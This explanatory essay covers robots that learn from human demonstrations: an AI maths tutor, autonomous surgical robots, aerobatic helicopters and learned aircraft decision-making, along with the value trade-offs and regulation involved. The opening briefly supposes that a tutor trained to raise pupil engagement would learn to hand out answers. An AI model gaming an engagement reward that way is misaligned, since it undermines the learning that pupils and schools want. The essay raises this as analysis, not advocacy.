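Pupils and their school can want different things from a tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of a version of Khanmigo that coached pupils instead of giving them answers. Almost all of the pupils tried it, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, often with just an answer. The learning gains were similar to those from practice without AI. If a company trained the tutor to get pupils to use it more, the tutor would probably learn to give answers.

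However, pupils who avoid a tutor aren't always trying to get out of work. The British teachers cut LearnLM's questions short partly because some pupils had already understood and wanted to move on. A robot needs to distinguish a bored pupil from one who is giving up, even though both may ask it to stop.

Maya's parents may want her to get high marks in June because a selective school will look at them. Her current school may want the robot to spend its time on pupils just below the pass mark, while her teacher would like her to spend a month on one hard idea. All of them could sincerely say they have her interests in mind. Recordings of her teacher would reflect some compromise among these aims, and a robot that copied it would carry the school's priorities into next year's class without anyone having agreed to them.

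The school could instead settle these questions openly and divide the authority. It could set the curriculum and rule out methods such as flattery, and parents could have a say in both. The teacher could decide how long the robot waits before helping and when it may let a pupil fail. Maya could choose between problems, ask for a hint or stop for the day, and have more say as she gets older. The robot would still learn her pace and how she gets stuck by watching her, but she and the adults could read its aims and dispute them. The school should also have someone other than the robot ask pupils, a year or two later, what they think of how it taught them. Their answers will partly reflect the robot's influence, so it would help to ask the same questions of pupils the robot never taught.

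## Surgical robots

Most surgical robots in hospitals leave every decision to the surgeon. With the da Vinci, the best-known system, a surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and the robot's arms reproduce those movements with small instruments inside the patient. The console can record every movement, which gives robots expert examples to learn from. Researchers have used recordings of operations to train robots that clip, cut and burn tissue by themselves, though so far on animals and animal organs. The recordings contain very little about how surgeons decide whether a patient should have an operation or when to abandon it.

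### Who controls the robot

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023 according to how much each robot does by itself.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 |
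| 3 | Plans a procedure for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Operates with little or no human involvement | 0 |

The three level 3 robots mill bone for new joints, take prostate biopsies and extract hair follicles. Experts disagree on the levels. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, and say that pacemakers work at level 5 "in all but name". These machines follow a program or an approved plan, and did not learn to operate by watching anyone.

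*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (ABC News, 2026) describes a study published in July 2026. One humanoid robot removed a pig's gallbladder with a human assistant, and two worked side by side in a second operation. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely throughout. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, and the operations took much longer than they do with existing surgical robots. But each humanoid weighs about 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 for a specialised system, so a small hospital could find room for one.

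### Clipping and cutting without a surgeon

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a research version of the da Vinci to do part of a gallbladder removal by itself. Before taking the gallbladder out, the surgeon has to clip shut and cut the duct that carries bile from it and the artery that supplies it with blood.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data and divides this phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then performs the same eight tasks on each tube. It places three clips, returning to its starting position after each, then cuts the tube and returns again.

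SRT-H uses two neural networks. Every three seconds, the upper network processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. It produces the next task in words, a possible correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines whether the task or the correction goes to the lower network. The lower network uses that instruction, with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments, to generate about two seconds of movement. Both networks learned by behaviour cloning. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

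The dataset contains more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours, from 34 pig gallbladders. To get many demonstrations from each organ, the people recording them repeated each task with clips that couldn't lock and scissors they didn't fully close, and made the real cut only at the end. They also deliberately put the instruments in bad positions and recorded how to recover. These recovery recordings supply some of what DAgger was designed to collect, and the *SRT-H* project page lists a form of DAgger among the methods for training the upper network.

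The robot then completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it hadn't seen before. It corrected several of its own mistakes, including an attempt to clip both tubes at once. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, but nobody took over the controls. Eight successes out of eight are still compatible with a failure rate of 31%, by the calculation in the section on checking.

In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The setting matters more than the speed because the organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The team did test the robot with red dye in place of blood.

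Robots have done less well on other tasks. *SutureBot* (2025) set a standard test in which a robot picks up a needle, passes it through tissue and ties a knot. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) describes a general surgical model that was trained on 601 hours of surgical data and completed the whole sequence in 25% of attempts. Even small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If each of SRT-H's 17 tasks worked 99% of the time, the whole phase would still fail about one time in six.

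### Sensors on a surgeon's own instruments

Surgeons do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, and the only record is the video. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded the movements of ordinary instruments by fixing small sensors to them. Each instrument enters the body through a *trocar*, a port in the abdominal wall that acts as a pivot, so the position of the tip depends only on the instrument's angle and depth. A motion sensor measures the angle, a distance sensor measures the depth, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open.

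The team recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal, lasting 135 minutes in total, on four live rabbits. In most of them, the surgeon only rehearsed the cut, because each rabbit has only one appendix. The team then trained a policy on these recordings and ran it on four other live rabbits. Two robot arms held the instruments, and one instrument could cut and seal tissue with an electric current.

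The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking between 14.7 and 34.2 seconds. In the fourth, one arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control. A safety program that enforces the arm's joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. The failure was due to the hand-over and is not evidence about the policy. The three successes are also weak evidence, because a policy that fails 63% of the time could produce them.

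The policy learned how to cut, but the surgeon also had to press a key to indicate the phase of the operation, and so still decided when to cut. The phases were approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut and cutting. A program was supposed to recognise them from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the control steps because the endoscope's pictures differed from those it had been trained on.

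### A lower error and more damage

Before operating on live animals, Yee and colleagues compared 31 versions of the policy in a simulator, with 16 attempts each. They measured the copying error, or how far the policy's movements differed from the surgeon's on recordings not used in training. They also counted *trocar violations*, in which the robot forced an instrument more than 10 millimetres away from its port, a movement that would wrench the abdominal wall in a patient.

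The policies used a vision network that had already learned from ordinary images. The team tried retraining different amounts of it on the surgical recordings:

| Blocks of the network retrained | Copying error | Attempts with a violation | Approach completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
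| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The more closely the policy copied the surgeon, the more often it did something dangerous. The copying error is measured only on scenes that a competent surgeon produced, so it misses the distribution shift caused by the policy's own mistakes. It is also an average, so a small slip in open space counts as much as the same slip against the abdominal wall. More retraining probably fitted the network to details of the recordings and made it lose some of what it had learned about images in general.

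A timing fault had a similar effect. The depth readings arrived about a third of a second after the angle readings. When the team left the delay uncorrected, the copying error improved from 0.148 to 0.138, but successful lifts fell from 81% to 19%. The recordings used for checking presumably had the same delay, so a policy that pushed the instrument in at the wrong moment still matched them well.

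The team chose the version that most often completed the approach safely, rather than the one with the fewest violations, because a robot that does nothing commits no violations.

They also deliberately withheld the current position of the instruments' jaws from the policy, although it controlled them. In the recordings, jaws that are closed at one moment are nearly always closed a tenth of a second later, so a policy that receives their position can copy the surgeon accurately just by leaving them as they are. Yee and colleagues describe what it learns as "it is closed now, so keep closing". Such a policy doesn't need to learn what the tissue looks like when a surgeon decides to grip it. This is the same kind of mistake as ALVINN's reliance on the ditch beside the road. Without the jaw position, the policy has to use the picture.

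### What the recordings leave out

Both projects set out to teach technique, and they largely succeeded. A surgeon's values show mainly in other decisions:

- Whether to operate. Every recording starts after somebody has decided to, and no dataset of operations includes the patients a surgeon sent home.
- Which tube is which. Cutting the wrong one is among the worst mistakes in gallbladder surgery. Hansen and colleagues' team separated the duct from the artery before they started recording.
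- What to do about unusual anatomy. They excluded about 10% of the organs because the tubes crossed or branched, which is when a surgeon has to think hardest.
- When to stop. SRT-H's upper network chooses among the 17 tasks and 18 kinds of corrective movement, and giving up isn't one of them. Yee and colleagues' phase program could only move forwards, so it couldn't represent a surgeon who had second thoughts about cutting.
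- How much risk this patient accepts. A pig's gallbladder on a bench doesn't belong to a patient.

SRT-H also learned from non-surgeons, two research assistants without clinical backgrounds whom a surgical resident had trained. This is a sensible way to collect 18,000 examples of placing a clip, but even a perfect method for inferring values would have found only the values of people following a recording protocol.

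A robot that holds the camera may learn slightly more about what concerns a surgeon. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes one that learned, among other things, where surgeons direct their attention as an operation proceeds. In live trials, it gave a better view than a human assistant, with less effort for the surgeon. What surgeons want to see hints at what worries them, but it doesn't show what they would give up to avoid it.

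### Two patients with the same gallbladder

Suppose Omar and Ruth are the same age and have identical scans. During each operation, the surgeon finds the same scarring around the bile duct. She can finish removing the gallbladder, with a 2% chance of injuring the main duct, which would mean months of treatment. Or she can leave the part nearest the duct in place. That avoids the injury, but there is a 10% chance that gallstones will return and the patient will need a second operation. (The figures are invented.)

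Omar works on cargo ships and is often days from a hospital, so he badly wants to avoid a relapse. Ruth lives ten minutes from a hospital and would find a second operation a nuisance. Both rate a duct injury at −100, but Omar rates a relapse at −40 and Ruth rates it at −10.

| | Finish the removal | Leave part behind |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.02 × (−100) = −2 | 0.10 × (−40) = −4 |
| Ruth | 0.02 × (−100) = −2 | 0.10 × (−10) = −1 |

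The surgeon should finish Omar's operation and stop short in Ruth's. Video of the two operations would show a robot the same scarring followed by opposite decisions. If 70 of the surgeon's last 100 such patients were like Omar, a robot trained to copy the surgeon might finish the removal 70% of the time for either kind of patient. A robot that inferred rewards from the anatomy alone would rate the two options about equally good, although for each patient one is twice as bad as the other. More recordings of operations wouldn't help, because the surgeon learned how the patients differed by talking with them weeks earlier.

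With these risks, the surgeon should finish the removal if a relapse is more than a fifth as bad for the patient as a duct injury. Before the anaesthetic, she can ask the patient how the two compare and give the robot the answer.

Even then, the robot shouldn't simply copy the surgeon's decision. Suppose it injures the duct 5% of the time, compared with her 2%. Finishing Omar's operation then scores −5 and leaving part behind scores −4, so the robot should stop or let her take over, even though she was right to finish.

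### Surgeons who disagree

Two surgeons may treat the same kind of scarring differently because their patients differ, their skills differ or they disagree about what is best. One of them may also have a bad habit, such as pulling too hard on tissue or leaving the electric current on too long. These habits do no visible harm in practice on a bench, and the harm to a patient may appear after the recording ends.

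Engineers can remove some of the variation by setting rules. Hansen and colleagues displayed boxes in the operator's headset to show where the instruments should start and finish. Yee and colleagues limited their robot arms to 50 millimetres a second, although the surgeon's fastest movements reached about 110. These rules make the data more consistent, but they also let whoever writes the protocol decide which habits the robot learns.

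Patient outcomes would be a better guide, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose one surgeon's patients have leaks after 4% of operations and another's after 2%. A hospital would need about 1,100 operations from each surgeon to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 150 operations a year, that takes more than seven years, and the surgeon with more leaks may just be taking harder cases. Copying what most surgeons do is quicker, but most surgeons trained at one hospital may share the same fault.

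It therefore makes sense for engineers to keep each surgeon's recordings separate and to ask a group of surgeons about the moments where the recordings differ. If the group can explain a difference by something about the patient, the robot needs that fact as an input. If they agree that one surgeon was wrong, the engineers can drop the recordings of that mistake. If they still disagree, the robot should leave the decision to whoever is in charge of the operation.

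### Consent and responsibility

A patient who consents to "robotic surgery" today is agreeing to an operation by a surgeon at a console. If a learned policy will do the cutting, the patient should know that, along with how often the policy has failed and who will take over if it does. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review of the field, treats the wording of consent forms for such operations as an open question.

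Using surgical recordings as training data also requires consent. According to the review, surgical video is hard to make anonymous, and hospitals should tell surgeons when using their recordings to train a model. A surgeon may also object if a hospital uses the same recordings to judge her performance.

Responsibility is simple as long as the surgeon controls every movement. Lee and colleagues explain that with existing robots at levels 2 and 3, the surgeon, who has to approve the robot's plan or action, remains responsible. Holding the surgeon responsible becomes less reasonable as the robot gets faster. In one of the rabbits, the policy was in control for 14.7 seconds and applied current for 3.2 of them. The surgeon could take over at any moment, but would have had very little time to notice if the jaws had closed on the wrong tissue. Gumbs and colleagues want surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers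 to share responsibility.

A better arrangement would give the surgeon real decisions to make before any irreversible step. SRT-H already stops when it needs a new clip or a different tool, and it has to change tools before it can cut. A surgeon could use that pause to confirm which tube the robot is about to cut. Yee and colleagues also built in checks that don't rely on the policy being right. Current flows only if the jaws are closed, the system is armed, the policy has output the command twice in a row and a person has released a separate lock. The failed hand-over shows that a hospital also needs someone in the room who can still do the operation by hand.

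### Rules for devices that learn

The FDA treats surgical robots as moderate-risk devices. Lee and colleagues found that 90% reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show that the robot is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only 39% came with data from clinical tests. This level of review is reasonable for a new arm that a surgeon controls in the same way as the old one. But if each new robot differs slightly from the last, the series could end in a robot that nobody would have accepted as equivalent to the first. Some specialists expect the FDA to put robots at levels 4 and 5 in its high-risk class, which has much stricter requirements.

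A further problem is that a device that keeps learning may come to differ from the version the regulator approved. SRT-H and the rabbit policy avoided this by staying fixed after training, but a manufacturer would want to improve its robot with data from each new hospital. The FDA's main response so far is its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which a company describes in advance which changes it will make to its AI software and how it will test them. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time, though larger changes still need one.

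In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a mistake would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. A robot that cuts a bile duct by itself would rank near the top on both measures. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October the agency put AI and surgical robots among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

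Gumbs and colleagues argue that the EU's Medical Device Regulation was written on the assumption that a device stays the same after certification, and so can't govern one that retrains itself or slowly gets worse. They propose monitoring devices continuously and suspending them automatically if performance drops below a set level.

This monitoring can catch a robot that starts to misplace clips, but it could easily miss a change in the robot's values. If an update taught the robot to finish more operations like Ruth's, its technique could be as good as before, and its relapse rate would improve. A change plan should therefore require a new application for any shift in how the robot weighs one harm against another. The company should also have to report how often the robot stops, as well as how often it succeeds.

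## Aircraft that learn from pilots

Flying is easier to record than surgery because an aircraft already measures its own height, speed and angle, and the pilot uses only a few controls. By 1992, researchers were training computer programs on recordings of pilots, and by 2010 a group at Stanford University had model helicopters flying stunts better than the expert who taught them. But as in surgery, the recordings reveal much more about skill than about values.

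### From control inputs to goals

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged how people used the controls of a flight simulator. A learning program turned the logs into decision trees, which the group used as an autopilot that had to follow a strictly defined flight plan in the same simulator. For example, one branch of a tree might output a small pull on the stick when the plane is below 500 feet and its nose is less than ten degrees up.

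This was behaviour cloning, so a decision tree that started its turn at a fixed distance from the runway's original position would have turned in the wrong place if someone had moved the runway.

In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut built a system with two parts. One learned which targets a pilot sets, such as a rate of climb, and the other learned how to move the controls to reach them. The system could then reuse the manoeuvres it had learned on a flight path that also included new ones. Isaac and Sammut also allowed for reaction time. A pilot who pulls the stick is responding to what she saw a moment earlier, so pairing her action with the current instrument readings would teach the system a slightly wrong response.

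These goals explain why the stick moved, but not why the pilot wanted to climb.

### What the helicopter pilot meant to fly

The Stanford group began by having a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter, which helped them find a model of its physics and a reward function (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*). They still wrote the target path for each stunt by hand. These paths worked for flips and rolls at a novice's level but failed repeatedly for the tic-toc, because nobody could write down a path for it that the helicopter could physically fly. In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum.

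Their expert, whom Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* names as Garett Oku, could fly one, though never perfectly. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, therefore treated each of his flights as a flawed copy of a path he had in mind:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + random error

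The program sees only the left-hand side and has to work out the rest. The procedure runs like this:

1. The pilot flies for about 20 minutes, and the researchers use the recording to fit a rough model of the helicopter's physics.
2. He flies the stunt about ten times, and they keep the best five or so.
3. The program takes a provisional guess at the intended path and stretches or squeezes each recording in time until it lines up with the guess.
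4. It then calculates the path that best explains all the aligned recordings and also roughly obeys the physics. It estimates how noisy each measurement is, so the ones that vary most between flights count for less.
5. It repeats the alignment and the calculation, improving the guess each time.

The alignment matters because a pilot never flies a stunt at exactly the same pace twice. If the pilot makes a quick hop to 10 metres at second 3 of one flight and at second 5 of another, averaging the two recordings moment by moment gives two hops of 5 metres, which he never intended. Aligning the recordings before averaging them gives one hop of 10 metres.

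The drift term accounts for a pilot's tendency to wander slowly across the field during repeated flips. A program that treated this drift as random error would partly copy it. The researchers also added the pilot's advice, for example that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane. The program treated this advice as another imperfect measurement, because no helicopter can flip exactly on the spot.

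Once the program had the intended path, it used a simple reward function that penalised departures from the path and jerky control. A planner recalculated the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second. The rough physics model could be wrong by as much as 3 g of vertical acceleration in violent stunts, so the program used the aligned recordings to correct it at each point along the path. On its first attempt at a full airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 metres off the path. After learning from its own flights, it was 1.75 metres off.

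The expert agreed that the program flew better than he had in his demonstrations. It also performed "chaos", which many pilots consider the hardest stunt, after he had demonstrated only flips.

This method inferred what the expert was trying to do, so it could leave out his mistakes, whereas feature matching reproduces an expert's average behaviour. It worked partly because the conditions were unusually favourable. One man flew all the demonstrations and wanted the same thing every time, so the researchers didn't have to reconcile different ideas of a good flip. His errors varied from flight to flight and largely cancelled out. The researchers could measure success in metres, and a crash meant losing only a five-kilogram model. Where his errors all went the same way, the recordings couldn't show what he intended, so the researchers relied on his advice.

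However, the program inferred only a path to fly, and its reward had no term for people. It would have continued the loop even if a child had run under the helicopter. A safety pilot had to judge when to intervene, and the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch.

Abbeel and colleagues taught a helicopter to perform autorotation, a way of landing after an engine fails. A skilled pilot lets the descent keep the rotor spinning, then uses the rotor's energy to land softly. Their program was the first to land a helicopter this way by itself. Recordings can therefore teach the skill an emergency needs, if someone can rehearse it safely. But a pilot carrying passengers must also decide whether to aim for a busy road or a rough field, and rehearsals over an empty airfield don't include that choice.

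### What flies in 2026

Most aircraft that fly themselves do so without machine learning. A subcommittee advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed out in 2023 that autonomous aircraft can run on conventional, deterministic software. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, is an example. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system chooses an airport, flies there and lands, using criteria its engineers selected.

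Panellists in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describe machine learning as a tool for narrower jobs, such as spotting other aircraft, monitoring pilots and predicting maintenance. Where it does affect how an aircraft flies, the behaviour mostly comes from somewhere other than pilots:

| System | Where its behaviour comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Rules written by engineers | Lands the aircraft |
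| ACAS X | Risk weights set by designers, then optimised by computer | Tells pilots how to avoid a collision |
| Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser | A small neural network that replaces a slower algorithm | Suggests an altitude |
| X-62A, a modified US fighter | Largely trial and error in simulators | Flew practice dogfights in 2023 with safety pilots aboard |

ACAS X is the closest of these to a robot with a reward function. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning, whereas the older system it replaced was designed around particular scenarios. But ACAS X's designers decided how bad a needless alarm is compared with a collision, rather than inferring it from what pilots do.

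Airlines and manufacturers would like aircraft to fly with fewer pilots. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show that one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as two. If that pilot fell ill, the aircraft might have to choose where to land.

### A million routine flights and one fire

Airliners record every flight in detail, so a robot would have plenty of decisions to learn from. But pilots make few of those decisions freely. The airline's manual sets the reserve fuel, the minimum visibility and the point at which a crew must abandon a landing. A robot that tried to infer pilots' values from these flights would mostly learn the rules in the manual.

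Suppose a robot scores each option by its cost:

cost = 1,000a + wg + f + 5h

Here a and g are the expected numbers of serious injuries aboard and on the ground, f is the extra fuel in tonnes and h is the delay in hours. The robot doesn't know w. Some captains might count people on the ground equally with passengers (w = 1,000), and others might put their passengers first (w = 100). All the figures are invented.

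A routine flight has a storm over its destination. The captain's choice barely changes the risk to people on the ground, so that risk is set to zero in the table.

| Routine flight | a | g | f | h | Cost if w = 1,000 | Cost if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land at once | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Circle for half an hour | 0.001 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Divert to another airport | 0.001 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 23 | 23 |

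Both kinds of captain circle. They also make the same choice on any other flight where the options carry the same risk for people below, because w then adds the same amount to each option.

Suppose a fire has damaged the flight controls. The nearest airport is in a city, and the approach crosses a crowded district. Another is on the coast, with an approach over water, but the flight there is longer, so the fire could do more damage.

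| Emergency | a | g | f | h | Cost if w = 1,000 | Cost if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City airport | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5,016 | 2,316 |
| Coastal airport | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 4,127 | 4,037 |

The captain who counts everyone equally flies to the coast, and the one who puts passengers first flies over the city. Fuel and delay, which had a large effect on the choice in the routine case, hardly matter here. The choice changes when w is about 693, where a person on the ground counts for about 69% as much as a passenger.

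After a million routine flights, the robot would be exactly as unsure about w as it was at the start. If its engineers had initially assigned equal probability to 100 and 1,000, it would use the average, 550, and head for the city because of their assumption, not because of anything it had learned from pilots.

Recordings of real emergencies would help, but they are rare, and each combines different faults, weather and terrain. They also don't show what a captain believed about a fire or the number of people on the ground. The captain is on board too, so protecting the passengers also protects her. A robot learning from the recordings can't tell these two motives apart, which would matter if engineers reused its weights in a cargo drone with nobody aboard.

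A simulator can stage the same fire hundreds of times with different numbers of people below, which gives much better evidence about w. But the crew know that nobody will die, and they may be trying to please an examiner who marks them on procedure. I'd treat their choices as answers to a detailed questionnaire, and ask passengers and people who live under the approach path the same questions.

### What regulators will accept

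Aviation engineers normally write requirements for the whole aircraft, break them down for each system and component, and trace every piece of software back to a requirement. The FAA explains that nobody can do this tracing for the thousands of learned weights in a machine learning system. Some standard tests also stop being useful. Testers usually check that their tests have run all of the code, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can do that in a neural network.

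Engineers also grade each component by the worst harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). American and European regulators want to start with learning components near the bottom of this scale.

The FAA works case by case. Collins chose its cruise-level adviser as a level D trial because the pilot makes the decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Collins and two helicopter makers, Collins documented the conditions the network was designed for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing and which it considers a research topic. An aircraft that updated its reward function whenever a captain corrected it would be a learning system, although a manufacturer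 could collect the corrections, retrain the system and submit each new version for assurance.

EASA is writing general guidance first. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially exclude machine learning in level A and B components and accept only offline supervised learning, in which training on labelled examples ends before the system enters service. Its later proposals go further:

- In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning but leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.
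- In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it wants, including representative data, tests in abnormal conditions, monitoring in service and a realistic role for the human. It warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough.

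The two regulators hope to share a standard, ED-324, but its first version will cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE, the European standards body, is helping to write it, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development in June 2026. EUROCAE also plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

These limits favour copying what pilots do over inferring why they do it. Behaviour cloning is offline supervised learning, so a frozen clone that gives low-stakes advice fits the early rules fairly well. A planner that pursues an inferred reward fits them less well, even though people could read its weights.

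Engineers would also struggle to produce the right evidence about a learned reward function for diversions. Among other things, the FAA wants applicants to show how closely a model's output matches the expected output, and that their data cover the full range of valid inputs. Data from routine flights don't cover the fire. Even if they did, engineers would need a correct answer to compare with the model's output, and the two captains disagree about what it is. The FAA's roadmap doesn't help, because it leaves the ethical use of AI out of its scope. EASA includes ethics, but mentions fairness and public confidence rather than how to weigh one group's lives against another's.

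*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on EASA's June draft, describes a proposal to relax the required level by one step for systems that make flying safer overall, except where failure would be most catastrophic. Calculating that overall benefit for the diversion system would itself require a value for w.

So a manufacturer might get approval for a fixed reward function that ranks airports for a pilot to consider. A function that chose where a burning airliner landed would probably count as level A or B, and neither regulator has an agreed way to approve one at those levels. Test flights couldn't provide the evidence either, because demonstrating such low failure rates would take billions of failure-free hours.

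### Writing the rule down instead

The manufacturer could write w into the requirements instead of learning it from pilots. Engineers could then trace the software to it, regulators could question it, and the public could object before anyone flew. Responsibility would also be clear. The FAA insists that AI "cannot be a copilot" and holds designers accountable for what their systems do, so a company couldn't excuse a bad weight by saying that pilots had taught it.

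But written rules can hide a value judgement just as well as learned weights can. In the example, the neutral-sounding rule "Land at the nearest suitable airport" sends the aircraft over the city. Unless "suitable" takes account of the people below, the rule gives them no weight. Rules also can't cover every combination of failures. US regulations allow for this by letting the pilot in command break the general flight rules as far as an emergency requires, but a machine that had only the rules would have nothing to use in their place. Engineers want machine learning because they can't write a reliable rule for recognising a runway in a hazy camera image.

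A mixed design looks more practical. Learned components could recognise runways and estimate risks, while people set the weights and the limits. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward without accounting for the safety of each decision, and that safer versions add explicit constraints. Engineers can also add a separate monitor with a safe fallback, known in aviation as run-time assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, examined this approach and still called for new standards and certification processes.

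A monitor can keep the aircraft above its stalling speed and away from mountains, but flying to either airport in the example may be within its limits. Pilots' choices in simulators could help the manufacturer propose a value for w, which the manufacturer would then have to defend to regulators, airlines and the people who live near the city airport.
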